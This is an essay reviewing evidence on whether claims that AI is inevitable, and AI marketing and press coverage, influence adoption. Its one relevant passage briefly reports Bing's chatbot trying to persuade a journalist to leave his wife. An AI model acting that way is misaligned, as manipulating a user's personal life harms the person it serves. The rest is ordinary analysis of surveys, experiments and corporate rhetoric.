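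Learning how many of their competitors have invested in AI can lead firms to plan more AI investment themselves. *Innovation without borders?*, a European Central Bank working paper by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, surveyed 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries in late 2025. Each firm estimated how many similar firms in its own country, and in Germany, France and Italy, had invested in AI. On average, firms guessed too low. The researchers then gave the true figures to a randomly chosen half. These firms planned to devote 10.13% of their investment over the next year to AI, compared with 8.33% among the rest. When a firm raised its estimate of the share of domestic competitors that would invest by one percentage point, the share of its own investment planned for AI rose by 0.57 points. Beliefs about foreign firms had no significant effect.

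A similar experiment by Cullen and colleagues, with about 3,000 Italian firms, had a different result. Information about competitors raised the share of firms planning to use robots by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on plans to use AI. The researchers could not rule out a modest effect, and they suggest that plans to use AI may already have been too widespread to rise much further. About half of the firms that received no information intended to use AI by 2027.

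Both experiments measured firms' plans, but *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) also tracked whether firms adopted AI. According to the trial's registration, *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024), some German firms read about studies that had found large productivity gains from generative AI, while others learned how common AI was in their industry. Both kinds of information raised firms' beliefs about AI's productivity. A year later, this had made adoption more likely in firms where the person who answered the survey had a lot of authority over decisions. This suggests that expectations can influence adoption. But all three experiments gave firms facts about the present, so they didn't test the effect of telling firms that AI is inevitable.

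Tacheva and colleagues analysed more than 1,200 items, including company statements, news stories, policy briefs and academic papers. They write that both supporters and critics describe AI as "unstoppable" and "inevitable", and conclude that such language narrows what people can imagine and do. Their conference abstract does not report how many items described AI this way. A master's thesis examined 15 video interviews with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and identified nine rhetorical strategies, which appealed to common sense, leadership or expertise. It concluded that Google uses these strategies to present AI's development as natural and so keep it out of political debate. Neither study measured how audiences responded, so the effect on what people can imagine and do remains a hypothesis.

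More optimistic writing has the same gap. *Social Influence in AI Adoption* (2026) argues that hopeful stories about AI encourage adoption in East Asia, while dystopian ones discourage it in the United States. Its abstract mentions no data, and the regions differ in many other ways that could affect adoption, such as their industries and laws.

### Whether waiting means falling behind

Even if AI is certain to spread, a buyer may do better by waiting to adopt it. Suppose Tomas runs a small surveying firm and is considering an AI tool for drafting reports. This year's version would save him an hour a week, or 50 hours over a working year, but he would spend 70 hours learning to use it and correcting its mistakes. Next year's version will save three hours a week and take him 20 hours to learn, or 10 if he has used the old one. Buying now would therefore leave him 10 hours worse off than waiting.

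| Hours | Start now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Saved in year 1 | 50 | 0 |
| Spent learning and correcting in year 1 | 70 | 0 |
| Saved in year 2 | 150 | 150 |
| Spent learning in year 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Net gain over two years | 120 | 130 |

With these invented numbers, Tomas gains 10 hours by waiting. In general, starting now is better only if the time saved in the first year, plus the value of the head start, exceeds the time spent that year. Here he would save 50 hours and the head start is worth 10, but he would spend 70. If this year's version saved him two hours a week, he would gain 40 hours by starting now.

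Rapid progress can therefore be a reason to wait. If a beginner could learn next year's version in only 12 hours, the head start would shrink to two hours and Tomas would gain 18 hours by waiting. Sellers who promise that AI will soon be far more capable and need no training weaken their own case for urgency.

Learning early is worthwhile when the skills last. Someone who learns to break a job into parts and check the results can probably use those skills with later products, while knowledge of one app's menus may be worthless within a year. Learning early is also worthwhile when an early lead is hard to reverse. If Tomas's competitor uses AI to deliver reports in half the time, a client may switch and never come back. The table leaves out this risk, as well as the risk that Tomas could lose a client because of an early mistake by the tool.

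Tomas could try the tool without committing to it. By spending an afternoon testing it on an old report, he would learn more about whether to wait than he would from any forecast about AI in general.

Fear of missing out is the worry of being left behind while others gain from something. In 2013, the psychologist Andrew Przybylski and his colleagues published a questionnaire to measure this fear in people's social lives, where it might be about missing parties. Buyers can feel the same worry about AI. It is sometimes well founded, as it would be for Tomas if his clients were leaving. But an advertisement can make people feel it even when no one has estimated what they would lose.

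A firm that learns its competitors are investing in AI may follow them because it fears losing customers, or because it infers that they have found AI useful. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues tried to separate these motives by comparing markets, since a firm with few competitors can still learn from others but has less reason to fear them. Firms responded more strongly to domestic investment where the domestic market was less concentrated, which suggests that rivalry matters. In the Italian experiment, the effect on plans for robots was, if anything, larger in concentrated markets, which suggests learning, but the differences were too imprecise to settle the question, and neither experiment measured fear itself.

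### From AI to a particular product

The largest gap in the argument is the step from AI in general to the product on sale. Someone could be sure that AI will transform surveying, and that surveyors should start learning now, and still have no reason to choose one tool over another.

A correct forecast about a technology may not help customers decide which product to buy or when. Anyone who predicted in 1970 that people would one day make video calls was right, but a household that bought a Picturephone because of that prediction still made a poor purchase. Video calls became common only decades later, through different devices and mostly different companies.

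The more certain it is that AI will spread, the less a buyer needs any particular product, because people who decline it will have many others to choose from. To create urgency, a seller has to show that something about the product will be unavailable later.

Sellers can sometimes show that a customer has a reason to start now rather than wait. A messaging app is more useful when one's friends are on it, and an agent that has handled someone's email for a year may have information that a new one would lack. But that information also makes the agent harder to leave, so customers who expect better products to appear have a reason to choose their first one carefully. Muse customers risk little money but may hand over access to an inbox and a calendar.

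Eisikovits advises people to notice who is calling AI inevitable, since companies that sell it profit from its adoption. Their financial interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence, although it doesn't make the claim false. Some critics with nothing to sell also think AI is unstoppable, and regret that it is.

### Resignation and resistance

The argument that AI is inevitable could persuade people even if it is weak, but it could also put them off. Psychologists have found evidence of both reactions when people lose a freedom. In some studies, people rationalise the restriction and come to see it more favourably. In others, they show reactance, a motivation to win back a threatened freedom, and want the forbidden thing more than before.

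Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people's reaction to a restriction depends on how certain it is. In their study, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who read only the experts' view, those told the law was certain favoured lower limits more, and those told it was likely favoured them less. Both effects appeared only among students who drove often.

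Another experiment, with 258 American adults, concerned a ban on using a mobile phone while driving. Participants attached less importance to using a phone at the wheel when they read that the ban would definitely apply in the United States, and more when they read that officials might reject it. It made little difference whether the chance of rejection was "quite small" or "reasonable". Certainty had no significant effect when the ban was in India. This suggests that participants were responding to a threat to their own freedom, not just inferring from the government's resolve that the ban was sensible.

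In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They’re Stuck With*, Laurin explained that if she can do nothing about a restriction, "I'm better off if I just give up". But if she has a chance of beating it, she said, wanting the lost freedom more will motivate her to fight.

If people react to AI in the same way, claiming that it is inevitable would make them more accepting only when they fully believe the claim. People who think AI will very probably take over their work, but that a law or a strike might still prevent it, could become more hostile than if they had heard nothing. Marketing seems more likely to leave people with this kind of doubt, because they can see politicians arguing about AI and can decline to install an app. A firm order from an employer leaves less doubt. The effects should also be strongest among people with the most at stake, as they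 were among frequent drivers. An average across all customers could hide opposite reactions.

There are several reasons for caution in applying these results to AI. The samples were small, with about 25 students in each group of the speed-limit experiment, and some differences only just reached or narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. People's attention to a restriction may also matter, as well as its certainty. A follow-up, *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013), found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction. Also, unlike a speed limit, an AI product is something people can decline. The freedom they might feel they are losing is the freedom to live or work without AI, and someone who rationalises that loss may come to accept AI in general without wanting to buy an AI product.

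### The nearest experiments

No published experiment appears to directly test whether calling AI inevitable makes people adopt an AI product. The closest ones examine fatalism about AI's flaws, information about how AI can affect jobs, or the influence of colleagues' behavior.

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, asked about 500 Americans with management experience to recommend whether to adopt AI in two business cases, one on screening job applicants and the other on lending. In both cases, participants read that the system's decisions were uneven between men and women. Between the cases, a third read an article arguing that bias in AI is inescapable, a third read one arguing that algorithms may still be less biased than people, and the rest read neither. The first article lowered recommendations to adopt AI by 0.28 standard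 deviations, and the second raised them by 0.19. Readers of the first article also thought lawsuits were more likely and gave less weight to information about how the existing human process performed, even though the AI was less biased than that process.

The fatalistic article reduced adoption here, but it said that a defect was unavoidable, which is a reason to avoid the product. Someone who reads that AI's arrival is unavoidable may instead see a reason to use it. The two articles were also real opinion pieces that differed in many ways, so fatalism may not have caused the effect.

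In a companion experiment, Cowgill and colleagues varied only the presentation of an expert's report. One version repeated its points in mathematical notation and came from a physicist, and the plainer one came from a sociologist. The mathematical version raised recommendations by 0.27 standard deviations when the report favoured the AI and lowered them by 0.21 when the report opposed it. Forecasts about AI often come with charts and equations, and this result suggests they can influence managers even when they add no information.

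The German study of tax advisers comes closer to the claim that AI is on its way. Brüll and colleagues, whose final sample had 1,736 responses, first asked advisers what share of the core tasks in four tax occupations a computer could already perform. They then showed three randomly chosen groups the government institute's estimates for some or all of the occupations, and showed a control group nothing new. The institute's estimates were nearly always higher than the advisers' own. For an average change in beliefs, plans to adopt AI rose by 9.4 percentage points from 71.15%. Among advisers who had not heard of AI tools made for tax work, the share who clicked on a link to learn about them rose by 2.4 points from about 81%.

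Brüll and colleagues take this as a sign that the change in beliefs will lead to actual use. A click is real behaviour, but it takes a second, and they did not observe whether anybody adopted a tool. The information was about what computers can do today, so an adviser could conclude from it that AI is useful without thinking that its spread is inevitable.

Information about automation had the opposite effect on managers in the United States and Britain. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed about 2,000 of them one of three two-minute videos, which presented evidence that AI may displace workers, evidence that it raises productivity, or neutral facts about AI companies. The displacement video lowered managers' intentions to adopt or advocate AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, so about two in three who saw it scored below the neutral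 group's average. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, perhaps because most managers already thought well of AI.

The results may differ because the tax advisers had more to gain. Three quarters of them were self-employed, and after seeing the estimates, the advisers expected higher profits. Many of the managers were supervisors who would have to deal with the consequences for their teams, and the video made the managers see more risks and fewer benefits in AI. The messages also differed, since a statement that software can do a task is less alarming than evidence that people are losing their jobs. If claims that AI is inevitable work by making its effects feel closer, people's reactions may depend on which effects they have in mind.

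The remaining experiment, reported in *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025), concerns the pressure to do what others do. The researchers asked 245 people in Britain to imagine being new at a consulting firm. Participants read that either their manager or their colleagues usually consulted an AI tool, or usually consulted a senior analyst, when preparing a market report. They then read that they had chosen one of the two and that the client was unhappy with the result, and rated their regret on a scale from 1 to 5. Those told they had used AI reported more regret than those told they had consulted the analyst. The difference was 1.14 points when consulting the analyst was normal and 0.62 points when using AI was. Whether the example came from the manager or colleagues made no significant difference.

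Kornowicz and colleagues measured how much regret participants imagined feeling after a failure. The participants did not choose between the AI and the analyst themselves, but the results still bear on the fear of being left behind. If that fear had been strong, participants who imagined consulting the analyst while everyone around them used AI should have reported more regret than those who imagined consulting the analyst where that was normal. The two groups reported almost the same regret. In this scenario, seeing others use AI made it feel safer to use without making the analyst feel riskier.

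## How executives and the press spread these claims

Most of what people hear about AI comes from company leaders and the journalists who report what they say. The two groups often meet at keynotes, the long presentations that technology companies give to open a conference or launch a product.

### What a keynote does

A company demonstrating a product at its own keynote chooses the task, writes the prompt and can rehearse or record the result in advance. The audience therefore learns what the product can do under favorable conditions, but not how often it fails.

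Speakers also address several groups at once. Customers want to know what the product will do for them, developers want to know whether enough people will use it to justify building on it, and investors want to know whether the company's spending will pay off. The claim that AI is about to change everything gives all three a reason for confidence. Reporters get figures, pictures and quotations for a story they can publish the same day.

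Reporters at the technology site CNET counted about 143 mentions of "AI" in the two-hour keynote at Google's annual developer conference, Google I/O, in May 2023, according to gHacks' *The AI Show* (2023), and thousands of people shared a clip of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, repeating the word. Google joked about the repetition itself in 2024, when Pichai ended the keynote by noting that the company had mentioned AI 121 times. Engadget's *The Morning After* reported the count in its opening lines.

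*My Thoughts on Google I/O 2025* (Cybart, 2025) reports that a slide at the end of the keynote listed 95 mentions of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and 92 of AI. Mentions of AI were down from 121, but Gemini is also AI, so the drop doesn't mean that Google talked less about AI. Such counts also don't measure how bold the claims were.

The claims changed more than the counts. In 2024 Pichai asked the audience to imagine an agent that could return a pair of shoes by finding the receipt, filling out the form and scheduling a pickup. The edited transcript, *Google I/O 2024* (Pichai, 2024), presents this as the type of problem Google wanted to solve. A year later, Platformer's *At Google I/O, everything is changing and normal and scary and chill* reported that Google had stopped inviting people to sit back while AI did the work, and now wanted them to pay $250 and work alongside it. In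 May 2026, two years after describing the imagined agent, Pichai announced a test version of such an agent, Gemini Spark, which runs around the clock. Selected testers would get it that week, and some paying American subscribers the week after.

Some demonstrations take longer to become products. Oreskovic and Goldman (2026), in *Google's I/O conference showed how the company is being completely rebuilt*, reported that Google had demonstrated glasses with built-in displays on stage the year before but still gave no date for their general release. It promised audio-only glasses for the autumn.

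### Pichai's evidence of adoption

In 2026 Pichai spoke of "hyper progress", but he also said that people now want to see the value of AI in products they use every day. He cited the number of tokens, the small units of data that models process, as a measure of adoption. According to *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024, about 480 trillion in 2025 and more than 3.2 quadrillion in 2026.

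Tokens measure how much work the models do, not how many people choose to use them. By Pichai's figures, the Gemini app's monthly users more than doubled in a year, from 400 million to 900 million, while tokens rose almost sevenfold. Part of the difference comes from people using AI more, and part from business customers and software that uses many tokens per request. An agent that works on one task for an hour can use far more tokens than a person who asks one question.

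Pichai also said that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above many Google search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users. That figure shows how many people Google can reach, which matters to advertisers and investors. It is poor evidence of willingness to adopt AI, because someone who searches for a train timetable and sees a summary has not decided to try AI.

For investors, Pichai described plans to spend $180 billion to $190 billion in 2026, mostly on infrastructure, compared with $31 billion in 2022. Oreskovic and Goldman write that the figures appeared on a giant screen behind him, even though this spending worries some investors. Displaying them this way made the spending look like a sign of the company's confidence. Google's shares fell about 2% that day, but the whole market was falling, so the drop is weak evidence of how investors received the speech.

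Oreskovic and Goldman's article also shows how news stories draw on a company's keynote. It opens with students booing a former Google chief executive, and its headline says that Google is rebuilding itself for AI "for better or for worse". But the article repeats at least eight of Google's figures, and Pichai is the only person it quotes on the announcements. Reporters who have to publish within hours can question a company's claims, but they have little time to test its products.

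### The Gemini video of December 2023

A recorded demonstration gives a company even more control. In December 2023 Google released a video that its staff had made by giving Gemini still images and typed prompts. In the video, Gemini seemed to watch a person draw, play games and do tricks, and to comment aloud as it happened. A note with the video said that Google had reduced delays and shortened the answers, but viewers could easily have believed they were watching a live conversation.

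In one scene, a person makes three hand gestures in turn, and Gemini then identifies the game as rock, paper, scissors. Google explained in a blog post that staff had actually shown the model all three gestures together, asked what the person was doing, and hinted that it was a game.

The model did identify the game, so the video contained some real evidence of its abilities. But Google misrepresented how much help the model needed and how quickly and naturally people could talk with it. Those are the things that matter to someone deciding whether to use an assistant every day. Google later released a version of Gemini that can talk about what a phone's camera sees, but customers who tried Gemini in December 2023 because of the video would not have found that feature.

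### Do launch events attract interest?

Apple's events can be used to study whether the way executives talk affects the public. During the pandemic, the company switched from live launches to recorded broadcasts, and it kept the new format afterwards. *Modifying Language for a Higher Goal* (2024) compares the language of its iPhone events from 2016 to 2022. In the recorded events, presenters used longer and more varied words and fewer short sentences, and the text was harder to read. The researchers also examined how often Americans searched Google for the iPhone, Mac, iPad and Apple Watch.

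These data cannot show that the language caused any change in searches. Apple changed the format and the wording at the same time, during a pandemic that was changing how people worked and shopped, and each event introduced different products. People search for the iPhone when a new one comes out, however the presenters describe it. The comparison also included only four live events and three recorded ones. The search data covered the five years before March 2023, so they missed the live events of 2016 and 2017.

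### How chatbots became famous

Claims about AI also reach the public outside keynotes. Bareis studied three other channels from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to August 2024. He examined current and archived versions of six chatbots' websites. He read posts, essays and interviews by 17 prominent technology figures, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. He also read 86 New York Times articles, which he selected by hand from several hundred search results. He looked for recurring metaphors, motifs and stories, and concluded that the excitement about chatbots rested on four "building blocks".

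Bareis calls one of them strategic ignorance. ChatGPT's opening page had the invitation "Ask me anything", and Meta's chatbot had a similar one. He argues that this presented the chatbots as sources of knowledge, although they generated text from statistical patterns and often made up facts. He acknowledges in a note that Google, IBM and the French company Mistral designed more sober pages, so the pattern was far from universal among the six. His technical objection also fits the ChatGPT of 2022 much better than its successors. He writes that language models are not designed to represent the world, but many chatbots can now look up sources, and the best models can write proofs that a computer can check.

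Bareis calls another building block "the weird and eerie". Musk called ChatGPT "scary good" within days of its release. In February 2023, the Times journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Bareis thinks such stories drew as much attention to chatbots as praise did, because they made the software seem powerful and humanlike.

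The press contributed most to what Bareis calls "the battle", the story of technology giants racing to beat one another. Bareis finds that the Times used the race metaphor more than the chief executives did. The newspaper wrote of an "A.I. arms race", whereas Pichai told it he sometimes worried when people used the word "race". This is some evidence against the idea that journalists simply pass on what companies tell them. A race makes a better story than a series of product updates, and it also supports the claim that nobody can stop.

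The last building block, "crossing the line of the normal", combines promises of salvation with fears of catastrophe. In February 2023 Altman called the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history. That spring, researchers and executives signed public letters warning of losing control of AI and of human extinction. Bareis argues that these warnings distracted from present problems, such as misinformation and the concentration of power in a few companies.

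His own views influence these conclusions. He describes some of the companies and executives as reckless, and writes that Altman uses OpenAI's blog to "preach his gospel". His list of influential figures includes both people who run AI companies and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientists known for their warnings. He treats praise, fear and talk of competition all as contributing to hype, so it is hard to think of a prominent statement about chatbots that would count against his account. He also doesn't report how many of the 86 articles contain each building block, or how many contain none, so his examples show that these stories existed but not how common they were.

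Bareis also did not measure how readers responded. ChatGPT gained 100 million users within about two months, but publicity is only one possible explanation, as with Muse's downloads. ChatGPT was also free, easy to use and better at conversation than anything most people had tried.

### What executives write at length

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) used counts to assess how far powerful people in AI express an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He calls this trust the "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine". From a list of 19 executives and investors, he chose the seven who had written most on the subject and took two texts from each. The 14 texts date from 2017 to 2025 and include essays by Altman, Pichai, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the investor Marc Andreessen.

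He labelled passages that express the doctrine and passages that contradict it, gave each label a weight of 1 or 2, and adjusted for length by counting per 1,000 words. If *P* is the weighted total for the doctrine and *A* the total against it, then:

- adherence = *P* − *A*
- balance = the smaller of *P* and *A*, divided by *P* + *A*

A text with 30 points for the doctrine and 10 against would have an adherence of 20 and a balance of 0.25. A balance of 0 means the text is completely one-sided, and 0.5 means both sides have equal points.

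Average adherence was 13.4, but scores varied widely. Altman's 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* scored 55, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy had the lowest score, well below zero. Five of the seven authors scored higher on their later text than on their earlier one. Pichai, for example, went from −6 in a 2020 article in favour of regulating AI to 29 in a 2025 speech about a "golden age of innovation".

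Ten of the 14 texts present a vision of a near-utopian future and describe technology as the main or inevitable force behind progress. Marketing similarly pairs claims that AI is revolutionary with claims that it is inevitable. The match is loose, though, because an author can call technology the main source of progress without claiming that it is unstoppable.

Pérez-Urbina also found that in 13 texts the writers acknowledge risks, but always go on to manage, justify or resolve the concern in a way that supports the doctrine, often by proposing more technology. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, did this in a 2026 interview quoted in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026). He conceded that the world would use much more fossil fuel over the next four or five years, then advised anyone who wants a sustainable future to "lean into AI". Luccioni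 and LaCroix object that the AI methods most useful for climate work are mostly much smaller than the models for which companies are building huge data centres.

The scoring system makes this pattern easier to find. Suppose an executive writes that critics fear AI will help fraudsters, that the danger is real, and that banks can use software to detect the fraud. Mentioning the critics adds one point for the doctrine, proposing software adds two, and admitting the danger subtracts one. The passage therefore scores +2, whether or not the software works. Correctly refuting a false accusation also adds a point for the doctrine. Pérez-Urbina acknowledges that his weights are subjective and gives reasons for them, but a researcher who thought technical solutions were often right would have designed a different scale.

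The scores are also a poor guide to what anyone believes. Altman's two texts, both from 2024, scored 9.5 and 55. The first was about who will control AI, and the second celebrated its promise. Pérez-Urbina cautions that authors adapt to their audience and purpose. He left out keynotes, interviews and social media posts, where executives may talk differently. He also does not claim that the texts changed what the public thinks or does.

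### Are warnings also advertisements?

Some critics argue that executives promote AI even when they warn about it. Luccioni and LaCroix write that saying a technology could destroy civilisation "implicitly certifies its immense power", and so its value. They add that warnings can justify investment in supposedly safer systems. Warnings can also justify strict licensing rules, which large companies can more easily afford to comply with than small ones. Debate about a future superintelligence may also draw attention away from the water and electricity that data centres use today.

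A study of OpenAI gives this view some support. *The Power of Inevitability* (Nieborg, Karppi and boyd, 2025) examines 44 texts by or about the company, including blog posts, testimony to Congress, podcasts and magazine articles. It concludes that OpenAI's leaders present the company as both the creator of artificial general intelligence and its gatekeeper. In 2023, for instance, OpenAI wrote that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail, "so we have to get it right". In this account, the danger is real, but the only choice left is who builds the technology. In 2025 OpenAI warned that if the United States did not attract $175 billion waiting to be invested in AI projects, the money would go to projects backed by China.

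Nieborg and colleagues show that these warnings serve OpenAI's interests. As with claims of inevitability, that doesn't make them false. A drug company that warned of a coming epidemic would also profit from the fear, even if the warning were correct.

The argument also doesn't easily explain why many people with no AI to sell warn about it. Bengio was a university professor when he took his concerns to the US Senate in 2023. Hinton left Google that year so that he could speak freely about the dangers. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, which makes it unlikely that he was trying to promote OpenAI's products. OpenAI later let departing staff keep their shares.

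Luccioni and LaCroix claim that the main proponents of catastrophic risk are the leaders and investors of the top AI companies. The record from 2023 only partly supports this. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Of the 19 executives and investors on Pérez-Urbina's list, only Musk signed, and he announced a rival AI company that July. In May, several chief executives, including Altman and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They had not signed the letter, which proposed interrupting their work, but the statement committed them to nothing specific. This fits executives who warn only when it requires little of them, but it also fits executives who sincerely fear AI and believe that a pause would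 let someone less careful take the lead.

Some warnings have a legal explanation. Luccioni and LaCroix's list of alarming headlines includes one about Anthropic, which warned of "existential risks to humanity" in a filing to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Companies selling shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks, and investors can sue if they leave one out. A company that thought the danger even slightly plausible would have a legal reason to mention it, so the warning is weak evidence of either salesmanship or unusual candour.

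Whether warnings help sell AI may also depend on who hears them. Investors could take a warning as a sign that the technology is powerful enough to be very valuable. The same warning may put customers off, just as evidence that AI may displace workers put off the managers in the experiment by Merritt and colleagues. Human extinction is a more remote threat than job loss, and warnings about it might affect customers differently, but critics who call these warnings effective marketing have not shown that they bring in customers.

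### What the press adds

Journalists have spread bold predictions about AI since its early days. In July 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early learning machine, to one day walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Reporters had seen a computer learn to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right. Sixty years later, researchers at Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism found that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

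Bareis reaches a similar conclusion about the Times's coverage of chatbots. He says the newspaper gave chief executives a prominent platform, used sensational headlines and sometimes turned interview remarks into headlines without their context. By contrast, Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* describes news coverage of AI as mostly neutral.

Both descriptions could be accurate. Bareis studied one newspaper, chose articles about what chatbots could do, and concentrated on a period of unusual excitement. Most coverage may be dull while a few dramatic stories, like Roose's conversation with Bing, reach far more readers. An article with a neutral tone can also spread a company's claims. A reporter who calmly writes that Google processes 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month is still repeating Google's preferred measure of success. Researchers therefore need to record who supplied the facts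 as well as whether the article sounds enthusiastic.

Journalists and researchers can also make these claims themselves. The Brookings article, which is about public mistrust, says that adopting AI arguably "won't be optional in the near future" and compares ignoring it to ignoring electricity. Readers may give this statement more weight because Brookings is a research organisation and doesn't sell chatbots, but it is still a forecast, like Pichai's claims on stage.

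### Experiments on news about AI

Two American experiments tested how people respond to short texts about AI like those they might see in the news. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned people to read a positive message, a negative message or nothing about AI's effects on the environment. The final sample had 2,142 participants. The positive message said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with energy policies and low-carbon power. The negative message said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Half of each message group read that the information came from a scientific source, and half that it came from a news article.

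Participants then answered on scales from −100 to 100. Those who had read nothing gave AI's effect on the environment an average of 8.5, so they thought it slightly positive. The positive message raised this by 21 points, and the negative one lowered it by 29. The messages also affected what people said they would buy or use:

| Outcome | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for an AI thermostat over a traditional one | Up 11 points | No clear effect |
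| Preference for an AI fridge | Up 12 points | No clear effect |
| Preference for an AI washing machine | Up 10 points | No clear effect |
| Preference for an AI security camera | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Expected use of chatbots over the next six months | No clear effect | Down 9 points |
| Likelihood of buying a chatbot subscription | Up 8 points | No clear effect |

Brodeur and colleagues conclude from the thermostat results that "optimism sells, but pessimism does not deter adoption". The texts suggest a simpler explanation, which is that each one mostly affected attitudes toward the kind of product it described. The positive text was about saving energy in buildings, and it mostly changed what people thought of household appliances. The negative text named ChatGPT, and it did deter people from chatbots, reducing how much they expected to use them. The exception is the chatbot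 subscription, which became more attractive after the text about buildings. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that some people may treat everything called "AI" as one kind of thing. If so, a company could benefit from good news about a different technology.

The source of the message made little difference. Of the many outcomes, only the preference for an AI fridge differed clearly between the scientific and news versions, and the scientific version had the larger effect. However, the two versions differed only in a few words and a link, and the news article was itself reporting research. The experiment did not include a chief executive or a company as a source, so it cannot show whether people discount a claim when the speaker profits from it. Like other vignette studies, it also measured only what people said they would do.

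In the Brookings experiment, researchers randomly assigned 744 people from a panel that represents American adults to read newspaper excerpts about advances in AI. Another 747 read about advances that did not involve AI. Both groups read about language, medicine and personal relationships. On language, the AI group read part of a BBC article about ChatGPT, and the other group read about how babies learn to speak.

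People trusted the AI advances much less, with the widest gap for relationships and the narrowest for medicine. Differences in how well people understood the advance, how useful they thought it was for society and what emotions it aroused accounted for 90% of the gap in medicine, 64% in relationships and 46% in language. For language, the most important factor was fear; for medicine, it was a lack of excitement; and for relationships, it was doubt about the benefit to society.

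These results don't show that news coverage makes people distrust AI. Both groups read news, and there was no comparison group that read none, so the experiment can't show whether the AI articles raised or lowered readers' existing trust. The paired articles also differed in more than whether they involved AI, since trusting a chatbot means relying on a product, while trusting a study of babies means little more than believing it. The researchers randomly assigned the articles but not the emotions, so fear may have reduced trust, or people who already distrusted AI may have found the articles more frightening.

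Brookings recommends communicating AI's progress with more attention to transparency, benefits to society and realistic expectations. Its results suggest that the right message may depend on the AI product. Reassurance might help with a chatbot people fear, but would do little for an AI matchmaker they consider pointless. The researchers did not test these messages.

### Booing at graduations

In May 2026, graduating students booed three speakers who praised AI in speeches focused on it, according to Nusca (2026) in *At Google I/O 2026, it’s AI, AI, and more AI*. The speakers were the property executive Gloria Caulfield at the University of Central Florida, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt at the University of Arizona, and the music executive Scott Borchetta at Middle Tennessee State University.

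Nusca read the transcripts and thought the speakers were mostly trying to encourage students to take charge of their future. He thinks graduates want to hear about themselves on graduation day, not about technology. Oreskovic and Goldman suggest that students were anxious or ambivalent about how quickly AI is entering daily life. Students about to look for work may also have resented hearing that a technology they associate with job losses was the future.

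Booing is public behaviour, so in some ways it is better evidence than a questionnaire answer, but it is hard to interpret because nobody counted how many students joined in and people in a crowd encourage one another. It shows that some students objected to the message or its timing, and it may show that they don't accept how companies are using AI, but it doesn't show that they avoid AI themselves. A few days after the speech in Arizona, Pichai opened Google I/O by praising the ways people use AI, and his first example was students preparing for their final exams with Gemini. Some of the students who booed Schmidt may well have used Gemini this way too.

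## Whether the word "AI" makes people want a product

Companies can promote AI without predicting anything. Often they just add an AI label, which means the words "AI" or "AI-powered" in a product's name or description. For example, a manufacturer might print "AI-powered" on the box of its new vacuum cleaner. This label describes the product, whereas small print saying that an advertisement's photograph was AI-generated describes the advertisement. If the manufacturer also claims that AI will soon end housework, that claim is a marketing narrative.

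A shopper may happily buy an AI vacuum cleaner and still object to AI-generated photographs of it. Most experiments so far have tested either AI labels on products or notices that AI made an advertisement or a text. Very few have tested grander claims, such as that AI is revolutionary.

### The experiments by Cicek and colleagues

The best-known evidence that the label deters buyers comes from six experiments in Cicek, Gursoy and Lu's *Adverse impacts of revealing the presence of "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" technology* (2025, first published online in mid-2024). According to Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions*, the experiments involved more than 1,000 American adults and covered eight categories of products and services. In one experiment, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that were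 identical except that one included the term "artificial intelligence". People who saw the term said they were less likely to buy the television. The researchers found that the term made people less willing to buy in all eight categories.

The tests did not always compare the "AI" label with no label. Electronic Specifier's *Why does AI in product descriptions reduce purchase intentions?* describes a test in which one group read that a television was "AI-powered" and the other that it used "new technology". Rogelberg's *Why do I need AI in my coffee maker?* (2024) gives the alternative wording as "high tech". Both alternatives also sound positive, so people may have found "AI" off-putting or just less appealing than "new technology". The version that left out "AI" without replacing it avoids this problem.

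The university's announcement and the press reports give the direction of the effect but not its size. The number of participants allows a rough estimate of the smallest measured effect. Rogelberg puts that number at about 200, which is probably the size of a single experiment. With 200 people in two equal groups, a difference normally has to reach a d of about 0.28 to be statistically significant. If all the experiments gave significant results, the measured effects were therefore probably larger than the conventional "small" effect of 0.2. The true effects may be smaller, because small experiments that produce significant results tend to exaggerate them.

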